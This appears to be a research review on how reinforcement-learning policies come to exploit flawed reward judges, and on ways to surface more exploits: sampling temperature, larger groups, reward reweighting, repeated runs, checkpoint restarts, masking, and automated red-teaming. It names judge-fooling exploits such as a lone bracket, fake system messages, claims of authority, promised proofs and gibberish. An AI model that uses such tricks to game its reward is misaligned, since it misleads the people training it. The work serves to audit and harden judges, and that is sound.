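In the earlier example, the policy starts with A at 4% of samples and B at 2%. A temperature of 1.5 raises these to 10.2% and 6.4%. By the time exploits make up 98% of samples, A leads B by about 8:1 instead of 26:1, and B still accounts for 11% of samples instead of 3.6%. Someone reading the samples would find B much more easily. But A's lead is still growing, and at a temperature of 1 the same policy would already produce A about 24 times as often as B.

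Most exploits are longer than one token, and a higher temperature can make them harder to find. Suppose that at every position one token has a probability of 90% and 100 others have 0.1% each, and that an exploit is one of the rare tokens followed by five of the likely ones.

| Temperature | Rare token | Likely token | Whole exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10% | 90% | 0.059% |
| 1.1 | 0.17% | 83% | 0.067% |
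| 1.2 | 0.26% | 74% | 0.058% |
| 1.5 | 0.52% | 48% | 0.0135% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the policy chooses the rare first token five times as often but completes the exploit less than a quarter as often, because it strays at nearly every second token. The probability of an exploit with one rare and one likely token, such as "{" followed by the end of the response, would rise from 0.09% to 0.25%. A higher temperature therefore makes the policy more likely to find short exploits and less likely to find longer ones, such as a promised proof.

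The break-even length depends on the total probability of the unlikely tokens. If each position has one token at 99% and ten at 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 makes the six-token exploit about six times as common, and only exploits with more than about 25 likely tokens become less common. Real models have both kinds of position, but the calculation is still a reason to prefer several moderate temperatures to one high one.

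Developers also often use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability. This can prevent a run from finding rare exploits. The programming runs by Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. With the probabilities in the table, that temperature would give the likely token 99.4%, so top-p sampling would discard all 100 rare tokens and the policy could never write the exploit. Some runs may appear free of a rare exploit only because their sampling settings exclude it.

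### More responses per prompt

Sampling more responses per prompt is the most direct way to find rare behaviour, and it doesn't distort the text. Deng and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64 and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. More responses could make exploitation dominate earlier, which they attribute to a better chance of finding and reinforcing an initially rare exploit.

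GRPO's normalisation probably contributes. If the judge only accepts or rejects, and accepts just one response in a group of G, that response has an advantage of (G − 1)/√G, which is 3.75 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. Each response in the larger group has a quarter of the weight, but the exploit appears four times as often. The expected update towards the exploit therefore roughly doubles, as long as accepted responses are so rare that a group seldom contains two.

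The number of responses in each group seems to affect entropy less. The Skywork developers found no significant difference in entropy between groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses when they made one update per batch. Token entropy would therefore be a poor way to detect how larger groups affect exploitation.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator, SimHack, that learns from a few recorded runs how rewarded responses to one prompt affect behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when exploitation would dominate in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, including those with 32 and 64 responses per prompt. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. Prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average.

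SimHack has only three categories, "correct", "hacking" and "other", so it can predict when a policy will start exploiting but not how many exploits the policy will find. Earlier exploitation may even reduce that number, because if a larger group mainly speeds up the leading exploit, the others have less time to appear before the policy locks in. Reading the extra samples for new exploits is a safer way to search than immediately training on them.

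### Paying more for rare responses

Two methods go after the imbalance itself and change the rewards so that good but rare responses catch up. GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA, short for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, to change the optimum under a KL penalty. Two responses are equally likely at that optimum when R(y) + β log π_ref(y) is the same for both. MARA therefore takes a good response z that the reference model often writes, as an anchor, and gives every other good response y the reward

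R′(y) = R(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

Suppose the reference model writes exploit A 100 times as often as exploit B, both have a reward of 1, and β is 0.04. Rescaling raises B's reward to 1.18, so the best policy writes both equally often. Bad responses keep their ordinary rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA made language models' responses more varied without lowering their quality, on tasks with and without checkable answers. It did the same for a model that designs molecules, and it worked with either direction of the KL divergence.

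With a flawed reward, though, MARA would treat every highly scored exploit as good. For responses that score well, subtracting the KL penalty from the new reward leaves a constant minus β log π(y), so the reference model cancels out and MARA acts like an entropy bonus. Gibberish that the judge accepts, and that is 10⁴⁰ times less likely than the anchor under the reference model, would gain 3.7 points at β = 0.04. MARA therefore removes the reference model's protection against responses that the frozen reward wrongly scores highly. This is bad for training a useful model but might help in searching a judge for flaws.

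Sinha and colleagues change the update instead of the optimum. Their method, IPS-GRPO, is ordinary GRPO except that it divides each reward by the share of responses in the group with the same outcome. A lower limit on that share keeps the rescaled rewards from becoming too large.

Suppose six of eight responses use exploit A, one uses exploit B, and the judge rejects the last. Under GRPO, both exploits have an advantage of 0.35. IPS-GRPO divides A's reward by 6/8 and B's by 1/8, which gives 1.33 and 8. The advantages become −0.27 for A, 2.43 for B and −0.81 for the rejected response, so the update moves the policy from A to B. In theory, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

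Sinha and colleagues used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, to measure what share of those answers a trained model could produce.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit given data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but on the causal task they depend on the settings. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO found 17.6% of the valid answers, hardly more than GRPO. The 43.9% in the table was the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and lower limit, and doubling the group size at the same limit reduced it to 25.6%. In a molecule-design task with a high threshold for quality, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 distinct molecules, compared with 418 for an established algorithm.

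Sinha and colleagues also compared IPS-GRPO with GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, using an entropy bonus in both. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. This is good evidence that counting outcomes can widen coverage beyond what an entropy bonus achieves alone.

Neither paper tests its method on a reward with known exploits, and there seems to be no published test of this kind. Sinha and colleagues caution that more diversity can preserve undesirable responses if the reward favours them. For example, if a judge accepts one correct answer and five exploits, and each counts as a separate outcome, the target policy for IPS-GRPO is right only one time in six.

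The main difficulty in finding exploits is deciding what counts as an outcome. On HypoSpace, a program can check whether two answers are the same. If every distinct string counts as an outcome, fresh gibberish is always new and gets the largest boost, so the policy would be rewarded for varying one exploit. Grouping outputs by exploit type avoids this but requires knowing the types in advance. The 14 planted families in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues would suit a first test because detectors for them already exist.

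IPS-GRPO also has to start before lock-in is complete. When all eight responses use exploit A, they receive the same rescaled reward, so every advantage is zero, as in ordinary GRPO. The method can strengthen a rare exploit that the policy still produces occasionally, but not one that never appears.

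## Repeated runs, restarts and blocking known exploits

A policy that has settled on one exploit rarely produces anything new, so a developer who wants to know which other exploits would have received high reward has to train again. The exploits another run can reveal depend on what the developer changes.

| What the developer changes | Exploits most likely to appear |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Close rivals of the first winner |
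| The starting policy | Exploits that the first starting policy rarely wrote |
| The starting point, by going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse | Exploits that the policy still wrote at that checkpoint |
| The reward, by rejecting the known exploit (masking) | The exploit that would have come next |

### How many seeds are enough?

Mei and colleagues make the theoretical case for repeated runs. Update rules with a high committal rate, which settle quickly on whatever the policy happens to sample, sometimes miss the best action for good. But if each run fails with probability f, independently of the others, then n runs all fail with probability fⁿ. To keep this below δ, a developer needs

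n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/f)

runs. The theorem accordingly states that, with probability 1 − δ, the best of O(log(1/δ)) runs of natural policy gradient converges to the best action exponentially fast. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, a run never tried the better exploit about 24% of the time. At that failure rate, five runs all fail less than 0.1% of the time.

The formula requires far more runs when success is rare, about 6,900 for the same guarantee if the best exploit wins only one run in 1,000. The theorem also assumes noiseless rewards and guarantees only that one of the runs will find the highest reward. With a flawed judge, the run with the highest reward may have found the string that fools the judge most often. Someone looking for flaws should therefore keep every run and sort the responses by exploit.

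In the robotics paper *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with different seeds learned substantially different ways to insert a peg into a hole. Some dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again to turn it, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on a real robot. The researchers chose the policy that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. The success rate under noise correlated well with real-world performance.

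Seeds can also change language models a good deal. Mendi and Bent measured an effect of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward, so even its sign depended on the seed.

If an exploit wins a share p of all runs, then n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs that the exploit wins | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
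| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a run in which an exploit took over lasted about 2.7 hours on one GPU, so 29 such runs would take about 78 GPU hours. That is practical for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, but few developers would train a large model 29 times to look for flaws in a judge.

Ten runs that all end on the same exploit are also weak evidence that it is the only one. Even if each run had a 26% chance of ending on some other exploit, all ten would end on this one about 5% of the time.

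When repeated runs end on several exploits, the counts can be used to estimate roughly how likely another run is to end on a new one. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of exploits seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If ten runs end on three exploits, with counts of 8, 1 and 1, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%. The reasoning is that if each run in turn is treated as the new one, two of the ten end on an exploit that does not appear in the other nine.

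More precisely, if f₁ is the number of exploits seen once and p_k is the share of runs that exploit k wins, then on average

f₁/n = Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the probability that n − 1 runs miss exploit k and the next run ends on it. The estimate is therefore correct on average for n − 1 runs, one fewer than the developer has done, which makes little practical difference.

The bigger problem is noise. Suppose there are only three exploits, which win 80%, 10% and 10% of runs. Ten runs would still produce counts of 8, 1 and 1 about 15% of the time, even though there were no more exploits to find. The estimate also covers only how often new exploits would win, so a chance of 20% could come from one missing exploit or from twenty.

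### Why runs from one starting policy agree

Any such estimate applies only to further runs from the same starting policy. Those runs share its propensities, and if they also use the same judge, each exploit has the same exposure (the expected number of rewarded samples per step) in every run.

In the earlier calculation of a race between two exploits, each needing 300 rewarded samples to take off, the weaker exploit wins about 12% of runs when the exposures are 2.0 and 2.2, and 29 runs would miss it only about 2% of the time. When the exposures are 2.0 and 2.6, it wins fewer than one run in 1,000, so a developer would need about 3,000 runs or more to be reasonably sure of seeing it. New seeds are therefore very unlikely to reveal an exploit unless it is a close rival of the usual winner.

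Repeated runs from the same starting policy are also weaker evidence because they share its propensities. The 18 exploited runs by Lyu and colleagues came from nine starting policies, so they provide nine cases rather than 18. Exposure was still the best predictor when the researchers counted each policy once. It predicted the winning exploit in every exploited run for all nine policies, while propensity alone did so for four and the false-positive rate alone for two.

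Starting from a different policy can change which exploit a run settles on, because it changes how likely the policy is to produce each one. This happened with the promised proof, although in the runs that settled on it, the competing exploit was also weaker.

Suppose 0.1% of runs from one starting policy settle on a particular exploit, compared with half of the runs from another. Ten runs from the first policy would have about a 1% chance of finding the exploit, while five runs from each would have about a 97% chance. So a developer with a fixed budget should probably spread it over several starting policies, for example models from different families or models fine-tuned on different data. However, an exploit found this way may never appear in runs from the policy that the developer wants to train.

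Developers can also plant an exploit that they already suspect. In four of their runs with two exploits, Lyu and colleagues replaced only 60 of 2,000 fine-tuning examples, and the policy went on to exploit the reward in all four. This method tests whether a policy would come to rely on a known flaw if it learned to use it, but it can't uncover a flaw that nobody has thought of.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

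Most developers save checkpoints during training, so going back to one takes less compute than starting again. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this for a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions using web searches and images. A larger model scored each final answer against a reference on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward also included small bonuses and penalties, such as a penalty for repeated searches.

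During training, entropy dropped sharply while the scores stopped improving. To detect this, Tai and colleagues track moving averages of token entropy, H̄, and of the judge's score, ā, over a window of w updates. They treat the run as collapsed at update u if

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

on several consecutive checks, where δ_H and δ_a are chosen thresholds. The second condition matters because entropy also falls when a policy is learning something useful. The training software then restores the policy and the optimiser from before the collapse, raises the coefficient of the entropy bonus to 0.005, and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

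After training resumed from step 20 in the reported run, entropy eventually recovered, the policy moved away from its reference model more slowly, and its validation score was higher than in the original continuation. However, this was a single run, and it changed both the entropy bonus and the learning rate. The agent scored 42.3% on validation at step 25 with a limit of 75 rounds of tool use, but 35.7% in the main evaluation, where the limit was 50. The results cover only five steps after the restart, which is a short test of an entropy bonus that had made one of the Skywork models break down.

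Tai and colleagues wanted better research agents, so they measured task reward and validation scores and did not look for exploits. Their trigger would work for a policy that has settled on a fixed string, since its score is flat and its entropy has fallen, but not for one that writes new gibberish for every problem, because its entropy stays high.

The best checkpoint to return to depends on whether the known exploit still earns a reward. In the earlier example with two equally rewarded exploits, A's lead over B had more than doubled by the time exploits made up about half of all responses. If the reward is unchanged, returning to this halfway point is therefore worse for finding B than returning to the start. If the developer masks A, the halfway point is better because the policy already produces B almost five times as often as it did at the start. Both points are better than a checkpoint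 from late in the run, when B has almost disappeared.

### Continuing from an over-optimised policy

The most direct evidence on restart points comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), who trained a policy with 410 million parameters in four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the preferences and to measure the policy's true performance.

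Wolf and colleagues compared starting each new round from the original fine-tuned policy, from the previous round's final policy, and from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final policies.

Returning to the original policy was the most reliable choice. Runs that continued from the previous policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that handled the preference data the same way but returned to the original policy improved in every round. With the compromise, runs improved steadily on average, but those that had over-optimised most severely did not recover.

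Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy for the failure to recover. This explanation fits the long waits for unsampled exploits described earlier, but the comparison can't separate the effect of low entropy from the effects of everything else the policy had learned.

Each new reward model in these experiments was trained on preferences over the policy's latest responses, so it should have overrated the old exploits less. If a policy can't recover even then, it is unlikely to abandon an exploit that a frozen reward model still overrates. But Wolf and colleagues did not sort the bad responses by type, so the stuck policies may have kept their old exploits or found new ones.

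Returning to the original policy also discards whatever the policy had learned, but that hardly matters to someone searching for exploits.

### Four runs with one exploit masked

Masking changes the reward by adding a rule that rejects one exploit. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their main runs with such a rule in place during both training and evaluation. They used the same judges, seeds and starting policies, though some of the policies had to be rebuilt from the same recipe. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted that different exploits would win after masking, and they recorded their predictions before training.

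In two of the runs, masking the exploit that the judge accepted most often did not change which exploit won, because the original runs had settled on a different one. A developer who had audited the judge and fixed its worst flaw would therefore still have seen the same exploit win.

In the other two runs, they masked the exploit that had originally won. With the fine-tuned judge that had accepted the bracket in Huang and colleagues' run, the run then settled on the exploit with the next-highest exposure, as predicted.

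The prediction failed with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge. The fake system message ranked first by exposure, and this judge accepts it on 30% of problems. But the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses, so the fake system message was hardly better than an average response and did not spread. The claim of authority won, although it ranked only third by exposure.

The expected-advantage score, which subtracts the average acceptance rate, correctly ranked the fake system message lower, but it put the promised proof ahead of the claim of authority, which won. Their exposures were close, at 2.15 for the promised proof and 2.04 for the claim of authority, so the result may well have been due to chance. The winning exploit had the highest exposure in three of the four runs and the highest false-positive rate in none.

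Exploitation returned in all four runs. In two of them, masking the original winning exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. This suggests that repairing one flaw at a time is unlikely to make a judge safe, but that it is a quick way to find more flaws.

The delays were probably short because the policies had 14 planted exploits, some with exposures close to the winner's. The line that the researchers fitted to their main runs predicts that masking an exploit with an exposure of 4 would cause a delay of about 23 steps if the next exploit had an exposure of 3, and more than 200 steps if it had an exposure of 1. If a policy had only one common exploit, a developer who masked it and stopped training too soon might wrongly think that the policy would not find another.

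### Masking one exploit after another

A developer can mask every exploit found so far before each new run. The main experiment suggests that this would often reveal another exploit. On hard problems, ten planted exploits did not take hold even though their exposure was above 1.92, the lowest at which any exploit took hold. In nine of these cases, an exploit with a higher exposure took hold in the same run instead, so these nine are obvious candidates to appear once a rule rejects that exploit.

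Suppose each run settles on one of five exploits, with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5%, 4% and 1%. Ten runs with new seeds would find about 2.5 of them on average. Five runs with masking would find all five if the rules caught every version of each exploit and each remaining exploit was common enough for a run to settle on it before training ended. These are strong assumptions, but the gap is large enough that masking would probably still find more exploits if they only partly held.

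Writing the rules is the difficult part. A rule that rejects only "{" may lead the policy to write "[" instead, which exploits the same flaw. A rule that is too broad rejects correct answers and changes what the policy learns. The detectors in this experiment flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, but the exploits were easy to detect because each made up nearly the whole response. A rule against reassuring phrases in health advice would be much harder to write, since a good answer may contain them too.

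Masking removes the competition, but it can't reveal an exploit that the policy never writes.

### Searches that penalise their own earlier finds

Other fields have automated the same idea. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes automated testing of an ice hockey video game, in which each new agent earns no reward for reaching a final state that earlier agents had already reached. The rule stays fixed within each round of training, so it is about as simple as ordinary reward design. It works because the game has a clear final state to compare. Using it on a language model would require someone to decide when two responses count as the same exploit, since a response has no such state.

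The closest work on language models is automated red-teaming, in which one model learns to write prompts that draw harmful responses from another. The reward is a classifier's score of those responses. As with a flawed judge, many kinds of text earn a high reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few.

Early remedies changed the objective. In 2024, Hong and colleagues added a novelty reward to PPO. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which aims to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. It then restarted from the original model and fine-tuned it on the prompts that had worked.

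The target distribution in this approach is the best policy under a KL penalty, so a GFlowNet that reached it would avoid the extra reinforcement that gradient steps give to common responses. But the target is hard to reach. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, which noisy rewards make worse. Its version adds safeguards against noisy rewards and against the model getting stuck on gibberish.

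In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) combined something close to masking with restarts. Every so often, they fine-tuned the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, so those prompts stopped earning a reward. They then reset the searching model to its original weights and cleared its stored samples.

To compare coverage, they fine-tuned target models on the prompts each method found and measured how often the targets then resisted prompts from all the methods. Every reinforcement learning method had the same number of reward queries.

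| Search method | Average share of prompts resisted afterwards |
|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) | 81.5% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with repeated fine-tuning and resets | 99.7% |

The novelty reward did barely better than plain reinforcement learning, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Yun and colleagues found that the prompts from the novelty and GFlowNet methods had varied sentence embeddings but were concentrated in a few categories of harm. This is the red-teaming equivalent of a policy that keeps rewording one exploit.

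The gap was wider in a direct comparison. After a target was fine-tuned on the plain GFlowNet's finds, about 31% of the prompts from the version with resets still worked on it. When the target was instead fine-tuned on the finds from the version with resets, only 0.07% of the plain GFlowNet's prompts worked. The extra fine-tuning added only about 6% to the training time. These results strongly support changing the reward between rounds, although the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the resets. Developers could run a similar test on a judge by repairing the flaws that one search found and counting how many exploits from another search still pass.

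Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, avoid both handwritten rules and changes to the target. Their investigator is a model that learns to write prompts that make a target model produce a given text. With direct preference optimisation (DPO) alone, it often collapsed onto asking the target to repeat the text. Each later round therefore starts from the same fine-tuned model and uses the reward

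log p_target(y | x) − λ log p_earlier(x | y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the desired text, p_earlier is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A prompt gets a lower reward if earlier investigators would often have written it.

In one test, the researchers measured the log-probability of the desired text, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average score | Best score among several prompts | Entropy |
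|---|---|---|---|
| First round (DPO alone) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third round | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth round | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The second and third rounds were worse than the first by both scores, but they found different strategies, and combining the rounds gave the best top score. Accepting lower scores in later rounds is sensible when the aim is to find many weaknesses, since an exploit that scores slightly lower is still worth knowing about.

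The benefit was smaller when the goal was to elicit false beliefs. With 25 prompts per target, DPO alone succeeded for 83.7% of targets and the combined investigator for 85.2%. Pooling three rounds raised success to 93%, but this took 75 prompts per target, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

Li and colleagues also found that a fully trained investigator could have too little entropy to be useful for the penalty, because it gave high probability to only a narrow set of prompts. In their jailbreaking experiments, they used the investigator from the second of 15 training iterations, which tended to follow a similar strategy with more variety. Anyone applying this method to reward exploits should likewise build the penalty from an early checkpoint, before the policy has settled on one exact wording.

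The penalty could fail badly on gibberish. Suppose the first round ends with a policy that writes 20 fresh random characters for every problem. Each string has a log-probability of about −91 under that policy. A new exploit of three tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a log-probability of about −41, so it would earn a smaller bonus than more gibberish just because it is shorter. The investigators' objective also favours fluent text, which should limit the problem, but a handwritten rule that rejects all gibberish would be safer.

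Returns diminished in both projects. In Yun and colleagues' work, the variety of prompts levelled off after about five rounds, and the investigators gained little from rounds after the first few. The searches may have found most of what their starting models could reach, or later rounds may have needed longer training to find rarer strategies. A developer who sees such a plateau could try a different starting policy before concluding that the reward has no other exploits.
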